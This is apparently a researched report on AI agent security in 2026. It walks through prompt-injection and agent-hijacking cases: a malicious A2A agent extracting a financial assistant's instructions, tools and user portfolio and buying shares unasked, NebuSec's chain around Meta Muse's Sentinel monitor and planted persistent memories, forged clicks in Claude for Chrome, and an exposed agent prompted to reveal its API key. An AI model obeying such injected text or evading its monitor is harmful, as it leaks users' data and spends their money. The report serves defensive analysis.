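A conventional program can avoid the problem by tracking whose request it is carrying out. The compiler, for instance, could have checked whether the user was allowed to write to the billing file. This is harder for an agent, because the administrator's request and the attacker's ticket reach the model as one stream of text. When the model calls a tool, nothing reliably shows which of the two prompted the call. Running the agent with the ticket author's permissions would have prevented this theft, but it would also have prevented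 any legitimate work the author wasn't allowed to do.

The test also shows a limit to the usual advice to give each agent as few tools as possible. The agent that read the ticket had only modest tools, but it could use those of the other agents in its team. Costello concluded that the possible damage depends on what all the agents in a team can do together.

### A malicious agent at the other end

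Both agents in the ServiceNow test belonged to the same organisation, and neither was malicious. An organisation's agents may also work with agents run by strangers. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different makers find one another and delegate tasks. At the end of October 2025, Unit 42 showed how a malicious agent could abuse such a connection and called the technique agent session smuggling.

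In a simple exchange, one agent sends a request and the other returns an answer. A2A also allows longer conversations, in which both agents keep a record of earlier messages. A malicious agent can therefore send extra questions or instructions before it returns the expected answer.

In a test, Unit 42 built a financial assistant and a malicious research assistant. A user asked the financial assistant for news about the AI market, and it passed the task to the research assistant. The research assistant replied with harmless-looking questions. The financial assistant answered them, gradually disclosing its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation, which included an investment portfolio. The research assistant then delivered the news summary.

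In another run, the research assistant's extra messages led the financial assistant to buy 10 shares that the user hadn't asked for. The user probably wouldn't have noticed anything in either case. The first test's log has 17 entries between the request and the final answer, but a typical chat window would show only the answer.

An agent can adapt its attack during the conversation, whereas Costello's ticket had to work as written. Unit 42 argues that this also makes a malicious agent more dangerous than a malicious tool, since most tools answer each call separately and have no language model of their own.

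The attacker first has to get the victim's agent to connect to a malicious agent. A2A agents advertise themselves with a description called an AgentCard, and an attacker could publish one that imitates a trusted agent's. An agent that has behaved well for months could also become malicious after an update.

The difficulty of the attack depends on who chooses the partner agents, although Unit 42 describes the technique as easy to carry out. A company whose administrator approves each outside agent would be hard to attack this way. The risk is higher on an open marketplace, where agents look for services themselves. Unit 42 had not seen criminals use the attack, and it says that A2A itself has no flaw. Because Unit 42 built both agents, its tests show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work on a commercial agent.

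### How Meta tried to contain Muse

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. It manages email and calendars, browses the web and shops through the accounts its user connects. 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* cites an estimate of 11.2 million accounts in late November.

Muse's design is much more cautious than OpenClaw's default settings. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta "designed the system to assume the agent may be under attack". Each user gets a separate virtual machine, in effect a private computer in the cloud. The agent runs in a container, a closed-off part of that machine with its own files and restricted access to the rest.

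The user's passwords and tokens are stored outside the container, and the agent never receives them. It works with stand-ins that Mathrubhumi (2026) calls surrogate tokens. Everything the agent sends out has to pass through Sentinel, a monitoring layer that can ask the user for approval. Other models and classifiers check the main model's inputs and outputs for signs of prompt injection.

In terms of Willison's trifecta, Muse has private data and reads untrusted content, so Sentinel's job is to control the way out.

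### One web page and three software flaws

On 20 November, the security company NebuSec published an attack that got past these defences. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that a malicious page could copy a user's private conversations and stored memories to an outside server without an approval prompt. NebuSec then extended the attack to take over the user's virtual machine.

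KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026) sets out the three flaws involved:

| Where the flaw was | What went wrong | What the researchers gained |
|---|---|---|
| Muse's built-in Chromium browser | A malicious page ran the researchers' code when Muse exported it, for example as a PDF | Control inside the container |
| Sentinel | It misclassified some outgoing requests | A way to send out chats and memories without approval |
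| The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system | Code in the container could break out of it | Full control of the virtual machine, including the stored credentials and Sentinel |

None of these flaws was a prompt injection. The browser flaw took effect while Muse processed the page, so a model that resisted every injection would have been just as vulnerable once it exported the page.

Prompt injection could still help an attacker get that far. *ИИ больше нельзя верить. Одна веб-страница заставила Meta* Muse переписать собственные воспоминания* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the researchers had the agent export their page. In a real attack, the user might ask for a PDF of an article, or an instruction planted in an email might send the agent to the page.

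The kernel flaw was so damaging because a container shares a kernel with the rest of its machine, and a serious flaw in that kernel can break the isolation between them. Antipov reports that NebuSec's kernel exploits worked more than 99.9% of the time in tests. Once the researchers controlled the machine, they no longer needed the flaw in Sentinel, because they could reach Sentinel itself and send data around it.

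They could also alter Muse's memories and chat history. An attacker with that access could leave instructions for the agent to follow later. This prompt injection, planted through the software flaw, could remain after Meta had repaired the flaw.

NebuSec said that each of Muse's controls had worked as designed, but Sentinel was supposed to stop this kind of unapproved transfer and did not. The boundary around the virtual machine held, and the researchers did not reach the server beneath it or any other user's machine.

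### What Meta fixed

NebuSec says Meta had fixed every weakness before the findings came out. Meta had not confirmed this publicly when The Hacker News and KIberblick reported the story on 21 and 22 November.

It is less clear whether anyone else had used the flaws. According to KIberblick, NebuSec said that no real users were affected. The Hacker News is more cautious, describing the work as a laboratory demonstration and noting that NebuSec did not say in its report whether anyone accessed user data before the fixes. There is no evidence of a real attack, but one can't be ruled out.

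The boundary that stopped NebuSec had a flaw before Muse launched. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the flaw could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal databases at Meta. Such an escape would have been worse than NebuSec's because it would have extended beyond the attacker's own machine.

The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026) describes a flaw in the Mac version of Meta Muse. Malware already running on a user's Mac could redirect dictation, insert instructions and steal Muse's session token. The token would have given the malware access to the agent, in addition to the considerable harm it could do without Muse.

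### The states' investigation

Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced on 23 November that his state was leading a multi-state investigation of Muse. The announcement came three days after NebuSec's report but responded to different complaints. *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (Vikram, 2026) traces the investigation to reports that Muse profiles its users and might have revealed one person's private information, such as a bank balance, to another. Knudsen's office has not named the other states.

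96.7 KISS FM adds that Muse may have read emails and text messages without permission, and that the bank balances reportedly became visible through shared chat links. KIberblick mentions that in October the web addresses of shared Muse chats revealed what the chats were about. The two reports may concern the same weakness, although revealing a chat's subject is a smaller leak than revealing a bank balance.

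If a balance did leak through a shared link, the user may have shared more than intended, or Muse may have made the link too easy to find. Neither would have required a prompt injection or a kernel flaw. Online services have long had both problems, but an agent connected to a bank account has more data to leak.

Knudsen's office sent Meta a civil investigative demand, a formal request for documents that can precede a lawsuit. It covers Meta's use of Muse data, children's use of the product, age checks, and any profiles of people in a user's life, who may never have agreed to Muse's terms. Meta has 30 days to respond. The investigators will also consider whether Meta broke Montana's consumer protection law by failing to keep Muse safe and secure, a question that could include flaws like those NebuSec found. The complaints are still allegations.

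### Four attacks in July 2026

In July, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, sees the same pattern in all four. People had given agents access to their accounts, a memory and the power to act, so attackers could exploit the agents' mistakes.

One attack involved Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model work with web pages. The security company Manifold Security found that any other extension in the same browser could make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Claude for Chrome waits for the user to click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks, but it didn't check whether a person had made the click, so another extension could forge the click with six lines of code.

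This is also a confused deputy problem. The malicious extension might have no access to the user's email, but it can trigger a program that does. The attacker doesn't have to write a persuasive instruction, because the built-in task already contains a legitimate one. However, the attacker can trigger only the nine built-in tasks, and the user must first have installed the malicious extension.

Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking", because Claude would then read the data silently. To steal the contents of an inbox, the attacker would also need a way to collect what Claude had read.

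Another of the July attacks poisoned an agent's memory. This attack and the forged click need different repairs, although Constantin's headline attributes all four attacks to the same flaw. Anthropic could fix the forged click with a simple check, because browsers let an extension detect whether a click came from a person or from code. No such check exists for a memory file, where a planted sentence looks like any other. The attacks are worth attempting for the same reason, which is the access that the agents have.

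### Criminals and prompt injection

The ServiceNow, A2A and Muse attacks were all demonstrations by security companies. By August 2026, criminals were developing tools for similar attacks on AI agents, using prompt injection, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

This is evidence only of criminal interest, because a tool in development may never work and criminals have good reason to exaggerate what they sell to one another. They also have easier options for now. For instance, the ClawHavoc skills led to infostealers that criminals could already rent and that don't depend on how a model interprets a sentence.

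### How often prompt injection succeeds

Attack success rates in 2026 range from under 1% to over 80%, depending on the model and how hard the attacker tries. The lowest rates come from the public contest cited by OpenClaw, and the highest from *SEA*, whose simulated scammer combined injected commands with a long conversation. The LivePI tests on a working OpenClaw installation fall in between.

The tests differed too much for the higher figures to show that models became more vulnerable over the year. The low figures are more relevant to a single hostile web page, and the high ones to a malicious agent like the one Unit 42 built.

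Even a low rate may be poor protection for a company, because an attacker can often try repeatedly. Suppose that an employee can file any number of tickets and that each planted instruction has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the contest's rate for Claude Opus 4.5. After *n* tickets, the chance that at least one has worked is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^n,

which passes 50% at 139 tickets. At 8.5%, the contest's rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it takes only eight. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, so the attacker would have to vary the text. Support staff might also notice 139 strange tickets from one person, though perhaps not eight.

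Meta evidently expects some attacks on Muse to succeed. Mathrubhumi reports that prompt injection occasionally got past Muse's guardrails in tests before launch. Meta now offers researchers up to $130,000 for a successful injection that affects a single user, and up to $300,000 for other valid reports.

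## Molt Road, the reported black market for agents

On 1 February 2026, the cybercrime research company Hudson Rock reported that AI agents were trading stolen credentials on their own black market, called Molt Road. Nobody appears to have documented the sale of a working credential there. The site was real and listed illicit-sounding goods for a few days, but it presented its credits as fake and its listings as role-play. By 9 February it had become an item-collecting game.

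### Hudson Rock's report

Hudson Rock's *The Autonomous Adversary* (2026) lists three kinds of goods on Molt Road: stolen credentials giving bulk access to company networks, skills with hidden code that would hand over control of a computer or empty a cryptocurrency wallet, and zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Agents supposedly bought these automatically with ransomware proceeds.

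The published evidence for all this is a screenshot of the site's listings. Hudson Rock did not name any company whose credentials were on sale, test any credentials or trace any payments. It keeps a large database of logins stolen by infostealers, so it was well placed to check whether the logins on offer were genuine, but it reported no matches. It published on the day it said the site had emerged, which left little time for checking.

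The ransomware claim is the hardest to believe. Moltbook was four days old and Molt Road was younger, so agents would have had to break into a company, collect a ransom and spend it within days. Hudson Rock named no such attack. The only ransomware victim in its report is Change Healthcare, an American medical payments company that criminals attacked in 2024, before OpenClaw existed.

Much of the report is openly a thought experiment. Hudson Rock asks readers to imagine an agent told to maximise its resources. The agent buys infostealer logs, uses a stolen session token to get into a company inbox, searches messages for more keys, demands a ransom and spends the money on exploits and computing power. Human criminals already do each of these things, so the scenario isn't absurd. But Hudson Rock describes both the imagined agent and the actual website in the present tense, so a hurried reader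 could easily think the company had observed both.

### From Open Road to a collecting game

The fullest account of the site is Cardiet's *Molt Road and the Automation of Underground Marketplaces* (2026), written for Vectra AI and based partly on archived copies of the site's pages. The site appeared at the end of January as Open Road, and its creator described it as "Silk Road but for agents". Silk Road was the first modern darknet market, best known for selling drugs. Permiso Security also noted the comparison, but reported no sales.

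The original categories were substances, contraband, services, weapons and documents. Listings included collections of jailbreak prompts, leaked training data, forged API credentials, memory wipes and "identity laundering". Agents could also earn bounties for unrestricted model weights and for ways to make an agent's memory persist. Daily quests encouraged agents to post listings, complete sales and try the riskier categories.

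Several of these goods make little sense outside fiction. A service checks an API key against its own records, so a forged key fails. Some login tokens can be forged, but only by someone who has the service's signing secret. An owner can wipe an agent's memory by deleting a folder, without buying anything. Cardiet doesn't explain identity laundering, which might mean only renaming an agent. Her list also doesn't include company logins or zero-day exploits, the most alarming goods in Hudson Rock's report.

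The site changed quickly after that:

| Date in 2026 | State of the site |
|---|---|
| Early February | Active listings and bounties, recorded trades, dozens of agents |
| By 4 February | Categories renamed services, consulting, development, content and other; listings and bounties gone |
| 8 February | A post on Moltbook alleges a flaw in how the site handles withdrawals |
| 9 February | The site reopens as a game, with no tokens or wallets |

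Before the rebuild, the creator had talked publicly about replacing the fake credits with real payment, so that traders would have "skin in the game". The site had evidently made some progress towards this, because the flaw alleged on 8 February involved cryptocurrency tokens held in its treasury. According to the post, the site recorded deposits correctly but could send tokens out while recording the withdrawal as failed. An agent that deposited 100 tokens and withdrew them could then still have a balance of 100, and could withdraw another 100 that belonged to other users.

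Molt Road had not confirmed the flaw when Cardiet wrote about it, and the amounts seem to have been small. The person who reported it said they moved the remaining funds to protect them after the team didn't reply. To an outside observer, this would look the same as theft. If the post was accurate, it is the best evidence that anything of value ever passed through Molt Road, but it doesn't show what, if anything, agents bought with the tokens.

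In the game that replaced the market, new items appear every 15 minutes in several grades of rarity. Agents collect them, trade them for closed credits and rise through ranks modelled on a criminal hierarchy. Cardiet's update of 10 February seems to be the last detailed account of the site, and it is unclear how long anyone kept playing.

### How escrow and reputation work

When two strangers trade online, whoever goes first can be cheated. Escrow solves this by having the buyer pay a third party, which releases the money to the seller once it is satisfied with the delivery. With escrow, one agent could hire another without knowing anything about its owner.

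Reputation helps deter fraud because sellers who cheat lose future sales. Suppose a seller charges 50 credits for something that costs 45 to obtain, for a profit of 5. Taking the money and delivering nothing earns 50, which is 45 more than an honest sale. Cheating therefore pays unless the bad review costs the seller at least nine future sales. If a new account is free, the seller can cheat, abandon the name and start again. A seller can also build a good record by trading with its own accounts, which is easy for anyone who can register agents with a script.

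Human criminals use deposits and escrow to deal with distrust. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) examines the trade in crypters, programs that hide malware from antivirus products, on the criminal forum exploit.in. Moderators close the threads of sellers who break the rules or attract complaints, and require a deposit of $500 to $1,500 to reopen them. They also press members to trade only through a guarantor, who holds the payment and settles disputes. One buyer publicly scolded a seller for ignoring the escrow service.

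The guarantor's judgement is hard to automate. Software can hold a payment, but it also has to decide whether the seller delivered. One commenter on Molt Road asked who would arbitrate if an agent delivered code that worked but was inefficient. Disputes over stolen keys are even harder to settle. Software could test whether a key works at the moment of sale, but the seller may have sold the same key to ten other buyers, and its owner may cancel it an hour later. A buyer can also copy the key and then claim that it never worked.

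### What would count as a sale

In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, the blogger Scott Alexander proposed a useful way to separate role-play from reality on agent platforms, which is to ask whether what agents write has real causes and effects outside the platform. An agent's complaint about a frustrating project is real if the project exists and the agent later avoids similar ones.

For a stolen key, this suggests looking for a credential that the issuing service confirms once worked, an owner who lost it, and a payment that the seller could spend. Each is weak evidence alone, because a working key might be the seller's own, a victim might have lost a key some other way, and a buyer might have paid for something worthless. Researchers may be unable to test a stolen key lawfully, but they can ask the service that issued it whether it worked.

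This standard isn't unreasonably high, since researchers have come close to meeting it for markets run by people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) cites a study of merchants who sold ready-made Twitter accounts. The study found that these merchants had registered 10% to 20% of all the accounts later flagged as spam, and estimated their revenue at $127,000 to $459,000 over ten months.

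Neither Hudson Rock nor Cardiet has any of the three for Molt Road. The site recorded trades, but it described the credits as fake, and its quests gave agents a reason to complete sales even if they had no use for the goods. A single person could also have run the agents on both sides of a trade.

Evidence from elsewhere doesn't show agents selling stolen keys to one another. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs found Moltbook posts that tried to capture API keys, but capturing a key is not evidence of selling it. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) documents a trade in stolen access to AI services. In October, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that stolen keys were powering an automated hacking tool on sale in criminal forums. That links stolen keys to autonomous software, but not to sales between agents.

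Alexander found what may have been a genuine payment between agents in Moltbook's first days. One agent offered $1 in cryptocurrency to other agents that would advertise its owner's product by reviewing it and posting about it. At least one seems to have done the work and been paid, so agents could probably complete a very small paid task by then.

### Accounts wanted on RentAHuman

The closest case to Molt Road that has been measured is RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 for agents to hire people, and which holds payments in escrow. Mehta and Deshkumar collected the 303 job offers visible there on 20 February and found that 99 had come through connections meant for software, although a person can use those too.

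Eight of the offers sought accounts in bulk. One poster's offers paid workers $12 to $15 for each Gmail account they created and registered with Google Voice, a telephone service. The larger of these had room for up to 100 workers and drew 87 applications. Another offer promised $150 for each verified account on a financial platform and drew 35 applications. In a different kind of identity fraud, an employer offered $60 an hour to someone who would impersonate another person in job interviews and daily team meetings.

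These are real, priced requests for other people's identities, and nobody has shown that Molt Road's listings are. But the workers would have created new accounts to hand over, so the accounts would not have been stolen. It is also unclear whether an agent or a person wrote the offers. RentAHuman labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that used a software connection.

Very few of the jobs seem to have led to a hire. Mehta and Deshkumar report that posters filled 0.8% of the places on offer, but their own count of 295 filled places out of 12,049 gives 2.4%. Of the 37 offers marked as completed, 35 had no recorded worker. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but was neither accepted nor paid. Escrow couldn't help, because the poster got the work with the application, before owing anyone money. The study is good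 evidence that someone wanted to buy accounts in bulk, but it doesn't show that anyone succeeded.

### "Digital drugs"

In the same weeks, news sites reported that Moltbook's agents were selling each other "drugs", pieces of text that would supposedly alter the mind of an agent that read them. David Reid, a professor of AI at Liverpool Hope University, wrote in The Conversation's *Moltbook* (2026) that agents had "established marketplaces" for these texts, which he described as prompt injections designed to change another agent's identity or behaviour.

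Reid gave no listing, price or buyer. His example of a hostile text is a psalm that an account called JesusCrust submitted to the Church of Molt, one of the agents' religions. The psalm, which nobody had bought, contained commands meant to take over parts of the church's website, but the attempt failed.

Tangermann repeated Reid's claim in *Bots on Moltbook Are Selling Each Prompt Injection “Drugs” to Get “High”*, an article for the news site Futurism that quoted three posts. One read "The underground is THRIVING". In another, an agent described "actual cognitive shifts" after its human had set up a drug store for it. The third said that agents didn't need substances because they could enjoy cryptocurrency data. None of the quotations mentions a price or a sale, and the only drug store they mention is the one the human set up.

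Other outlets differed on how seriously to take this. Tom's Guide's *From praising us to planning our downfall* reported that agents were "distributing" the texts and that other agents had posted warnings about them. The business magazine Inc. called the episode bogus in the headline of Gutierrez Chavez (2026), *The Bogus Moltbook ‘Drug’ Episode Highlighted Another Critical Vulnerability in AI*. Rootshell's *Moltbook’s Black Market* (2026) took it most seriously, describing a thriving trade with payment in "Moltbook's native token". It cites no transaction, gets Moltbook's launch date wrong by a week and concedes that there was no known large-scale compromise. Zhang and colleagues found that only 35 of 137,485 posts explicitly discussed the MOLT token. Agents could have paid without posting about it, but a thriving market would probably have left more trace.

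The goods could work, particularly if an agent saved the text in its persona file. But an agent's own account of a trip is poor evidence that they do, because a language model can write a convincing one without taking anything.

It is harder to see why anyone would sell such a text to agents. An attacker who wants to hijack them gains most by giving it away, because a price deters victims. An agent also couldn't inspect the text before buying it, because reading it would mean taking the drug and getting a free copy.

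Some people did buy digital drugs, but from another person. Petter Rudwall, a Swedish creative director, had already opened Pharmaicy, a shop selling code that makes a chatbot respond as if it were high. Mixmag's *People are paying to get ChatGPT high on ket and coke*, published in December 2025, lists cannabis at $30 and cocaine at $70, and names ketamine as the best seller. Rohit Bhargava reports that the AI researcher Nina Amjadi paid $50 for the ayahuasca version and got more free-thinking answers from her chatbot. The product did roughly what its seller promised, and the sale had no victim because Amjadi used it on her own chatbot.

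Rudwall also called his shop the "Silk Road for AI agents". The press had reported both the drugs and the slogan more than a month before Moltbook opened, so the agents, or the people prompting them, may well have got the ideas from that coverage.

### Does the mechanism matter if the goods were fictional?

Cardiet calls Molt Road a prototype, anticipating the objection that it was only a game, and argues that the way it coordinates agents matters more than its listings. With escrow and reputation built into software, one agent could scout a target, another could supply a tool and a third could extract the data, without any of them having the whole plan. She argues that this would free criminal markets from the limits of human attention and time.

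She is right that agents can trade through software, and lawful services already let them do so. ClawHub lists a skill for MoltsList, where agents hire one another for virtual credits or for escrowed USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Circle's *Agent Marketplace* describes a simpler arrangement in which agents pay in USDC for each request. These payments can be so small that escrow is hardly worthwhile. Circle screens the sellers and continuously checks their payout wallets against sanctions lists.

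But these services are much better evidence for her point than Molt Road, whose own payment system reportedly broke within days. The fact that one developer built the site quickly doesn't show much either, because a website with listings and balances is the easy part of a criminal market. The operator also needs a supply of stolen goods and a dispute process that buyers trust, and Molt Road never showed that it had either. More automation may even make it harder to win buyers' trust. Open Measures' *Increased AI Usage in Dark Web Markets* found that buyers were wary of dark-web sellers who had automated their operations with AI.

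A criminal agent might not need its own market. With a browser and a wallet, it could try to buy from the shops that people already run. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of this in simulation. Agents ran small businesses, many of which went bankrupt, and the pressure to recover losses could change which tools they chose. The options available to them were often harmful, such as dark-web activity. The paper also tested how readily agents complete a purchase when the web page hides its illegal context. No real goods changed hands, so the results are evidence of agents' willingness, not of an existing trade. They still give more reason to worry about agents buying stolen logins than anything reported from Molt Road.

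Cardiet advises treating agent marketplaces as hostile by default. This advice is sound whether or not her forecast is correct, because a listing can contain a prompt injection even if the contraband it advertises does not exist.

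## Stolen AI logins and keys in criminal data dumps

There is much better evidence of people trading stolen AI access than of AI agents doing so. Okta found thousands of session tokens for AI services in a collection of stolen data that criminals gave away in August 2026. Later that month, Anthropic warned some Claude users that someone had used tokens like these to get into their accounts. But the biggest losses Okta cites seem to have come from keys and services that their owners had accidentally left exposed, rather than from malware.

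### From an infected computer to a hijacked account

The theft usually starts when someone downloads a malicious program. In Okta's data, one victim in Israel had downloaded a doctored copy of the strategy game Hearts of Iron IV that contained an infostealer called Remus. IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026) reports that Wiz found infostealers in fake files for the games Roblox and Valorant. Wiz takes this as a sign that attackers are targeting developers' personal machines, although fake games must also infect many people who don't write code. The ClawHavoc skills on ClawHub used fake prerequisites to get infostealers onto users' machines.

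Thieves can rent the malware instead of writing it. Three rented families, Lumma, RedLine and Vidar, accounted for 85.7% of the incidents in Wiz's data, and rents start at a few hundred dollars a month.

The infostealer sends its operator a log from each infected machine. Operators collect so many logs that sellers release some free on the messaging service Telegram to advertise weekly or monthly subscriptions to the rest. Buyers can use software to search the logs for accounts on particular services, and Okta shows one such tool that includes AI services among its options. Vendors also offer "checkers", programs that test whether a stolen token still works.

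The buyer then loads the token into an "anti-detect" browser, which is designed to use stolen session data and get past security checks. A proxy, perhaps in the victim's country, hides the sudden change in the user's location. If this works, the buyer can use the account without logging in.

According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic believes that someone picked Claude sessions out of data that general-purpose infostealers had taken and used them to enter accounts. Some users saw their usage limits appear to refill and then drain. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (2026) quotes a warning email in which Anthropic told a user that it had signed them out and removed their saved payment method. Paganini's *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (2026) adds that Anthropic was refunding unauthorized charges. Anthropic's account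 is stronger evidence of hijacking than any count of stolen tokens, because the company can see how its accounts are used.

### The free dump of 2 August 2026

The dump that Okta analysed appeared on a Telegram channel on 2 August. It held 7 gigabytes of data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta searched it for the session tokens that particular providers set, then counted those whose expiry dates had not passed.

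| Provider | Machines | Different tokens | Unexpired on 2 August | Share unexpired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4,144 | 9,829 | 9,213 | 94% |
| Microsoft | 1,753 | 2,491 | 1,763 | 71% |
| Anthropic | 404 | 561 | 164 | 29% |
| Amazon | 245 | 349 | 254 | 73% |
| Gamma | 154 | 160 | 131 | 82% |
| Notion | 86 | 90 | 79 | 88% |
| Character.ai | 34 | 38 | 31 | 82% |
| Cursor | 26 | 32 | 16 | 50% |
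| Poe.com | 26 | 28 | 25 | 89% |
| Pika AI | 20 | 20 | 17 | 85% |

OpenAI is missing from this table because Okta counted its tokens separately. Many websites use JSON web tokens, which contain a signed statement of what the holder may do. Okta found 555 of these that were probably logins for AI services. It also found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them from OpenAI. A thief can't read an encrypted token but may still be able to log in by sending it to the service. Okta reports that 1,843 of the tokens, counting both kinds, had not expired.

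The top rows of the table are weak evidence of AI use. Google and Microsoft each use one login for all their services, so a Google token counts whether its owner uses Gemini every day or only reads Gmail. Amazon's figure also includes shoppers. Okta explains this below its table, yet concludes that AI-related session tokens were present on "the majority of infected machines".

That is true if every Google login counts, since Google's tokens were on 71% of the machines. Anthropic's were on 7%. Without Google, Microsoft and Amazon, the table covers at most 750 machines, or 13% of the total. The tokens that Okta counted separately would have to come from nearly 2,200 other machines to make a majority. ChatGPT is popular enough for that to be possible, but Okta doesn't say how many machines those tokens came from.

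Okta also found 24 API keys for Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter that still worked, about one for every 245 machines. It found them with TruffleHog, an open-source program that can test keys with the service that issued them. For its session token counts, Okta relied only on expiry dates.

Of the 44,791 JSON web tokens of all kinds in the dump, 17.7% included a name, email address or phone number in readable text. A scammer can read such a token to learn who someone is and which service they use, even after the token stops working.

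Okta sells software for logins and for detecting hijacked sessions, and its report recommends Okta products. That is a reason to be careful with the report's broad conclusion, but less so with its counts, several of which are unimpressive.

### Why an unexpired token may fail

A token that has not expired may still fail. The service may have ended the session early, for instance because the user logged out or because a company that monitors stolen logs found an employee's account in one. Some organisations accept connections only from known internet addresses, and a few services now tie a session to one device. Okta did not report trying any of the session tokens it found, so its figures are an upper limit on how many accounts a thief could have entered with them.

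A stolen token's usefulness also depends on its type. An ordinary session token is a random string that the server looks up in its own records, so deleting the record ends the session. A server can accept a JSON web token without looking anything up, which is fast but makes the token harder to cancel early. Services therefore tend to make these tokens expire quickly. Most of those in the dump were valid for between a few minutes and an hour, so they would have been useless by the time anyone on Telegram saw them.

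However, the browser gets each new short-lived token by presenting a longer-lived refresh token. Malware can steal that too, and the thief may then be able to keep getting new tokens until the service cancels the refresh token.

The expiry dates probably reflect each provider's settings more than how well it protects accounts. Only 29% of Anthropic's tokens were unexpired, compared with 94% of Google's, but tokens issued for a year are more likely to be unexpired than tokens issued for a month.

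### How typical was the dump?

The dump was tiny by the standards of the trade. According to daily.dev, the 2026 report from SpyCloud, which collects stolen data and sells warnings based on it, covered credentials from 13.2 million infostealer infections. That is about 2,250 times Okta's 5,871 machines. A random sample of that many machines would still give good estimates, but the seller chose what to give away in this dump.

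The seller's choice of logs could bias the results in either direction. A seller might release old logs that paying customers had already searched, in which case fresh logs would hold more live tokens. Okta says many tokens were still valid months after collection, so part of the dump was old. Or the seller might have included some attractive logs to win subscribers.

In Wiz's analysis of stolen secrets, by contrast, Amazon Web Services credentials made up 46% and Google Cloud's 13%, while AI platforms accounted for about 5%, mostly OpenAI keys. This suggests that AI keys are still a small part of what infostealers take. But the 5% understates how much AI access is stolen, because thieves can also use cloud accounts to pay for AI models.

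### Where the reported losses came from

Okta opens its report with three losses: nearly $1 million for one organisation, $600,000 in credits for an AI testing organisation, and $25,000 for a software architect. The likely sources for these losses describe something other than infostealers, though readers could easily assume infostealers caused them because the rest of the report is about infostealers.

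In the clearest case, an attacker stole an API key and used it for what would have been $600,000 of usage at normal prices. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, describes how one of its researchers ran agents on a personal cloud server in March, behind a vibe-coded dashboard. A flaw in the dashboard silently turned off the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. The attacker found the server, prompted an agent to reveal its API key, and used the key for three weeks. METR didn't notice because its tests normally use huge amounts of computing, and because the AI developer had given it the credits free. The free credits also meant that METR lost no money of its own.

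The figure of nearly $1 million probably comes from Unit 42's *Token Jacking*, published four days after the dump. Unit 42 had handled cases in which attackers took accidentally exposed credentials, connected them to a reseller of AI access within minutes, and ran up charges of that amount before anyone stopped them. The report refers to "cases", so it isn't clear whether a single organisation paid the whole sum.

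The $25,000 case is harder to trace. The closest public match is that of Jesse Davies, an Australian AI consultant, described in Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*. His bill was 25,672.86 Australian dollars, or about US$18,400. If Okta means this case, it gave the wrong currency. Davies says nobody stole his key. The attacker found a small web service he had published months earlier and sent it more than 60,000 requests, and Google's software attached his key to each one.

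An actual stolen key seems to be behind another large bill. In *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, Maruccia reports that a three-developer team in Mexico incurred the charges over two days in February 2026. It is unclear how the thief got the key. Google Cloud keys are easy to expose because developers used to treat some of them as harmless project labels and put them in public code. Tom's Hardware cites Truffle Security's warning that such a key becomes a Gemini credential once someone turns on Gemini for the project.

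The bills grow so fast because providers charge by usage and often set no firm limit. Davies had a budget of 10 Australian dollars, but exceeding it only triggered an alert. He saw the alert the next morning, after Google had charged A$10,000 to his card. Google had also automatically raised his account's spending cap because its spending had increased.

Google appears to have waived Davies's charge, but it had not offered to adjust the Mexican team's bill by the time Maruccia wrote about them. Unit 42 says organisations have very little chance of getting their money back.

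A stolen session for an ordinary subscription usually does less damage than a stolen API key. The thief can use up the plan's allowance but needs a saved payment card to buy more, which is presumably why Anthropic removed the cards.

### What the access sells for

Okta found AI access on sale at 70% to 90% below standard subscription prices. A thief who resold all of METR's $600,000 in usage at similar discounts would have made between $60,000 and $180,000. The victim's bill is therefore a poor measure of what the criminal earns, and some attackers may use the access themselves instead of reselling it.

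Unit 42 reproduces a Chinese-language advertisement offering Gemini 3.1 Pro, with extras such as video generation, for 32.9 yuan (roughly $5). Unit 42 calls this the grey market, and the advertisement doesn't show where the access came from. Okta includes a screenshot from a vendor who specialises in AI session tokens, but doesn't report the price of a token.

A low price doesn't prove that an account was stolen. Gizmodo presented a service called Poison Claude as a marketplace for access through stolen session tokens, but Okta had said that the service collected $100 sign-up credits from Amazon's cloud service and used them to resell Anthropic's models. This breaks the providers' terms but doesn't involve hijacking a user's account.

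### What thieves find in an agent's folder

An ordinary log of stolen data contains browser logins. If the victim runs an agent, the log also contains API keys in plain text, login details for the tools the agent uses, and files describing the victim.

Hudson Rock reported the first known theft of an OpenClaw agent's files in February 2026. Hudson Rock found them in the data from one infected machine. They included:

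- the main configuration file, with the owner's email address and a gateway token, which programs use to connect to the agent
- a private encryption key that identifies the owner's device to OpenClaw
- the agent's persona file, operating instructions and long-term memory

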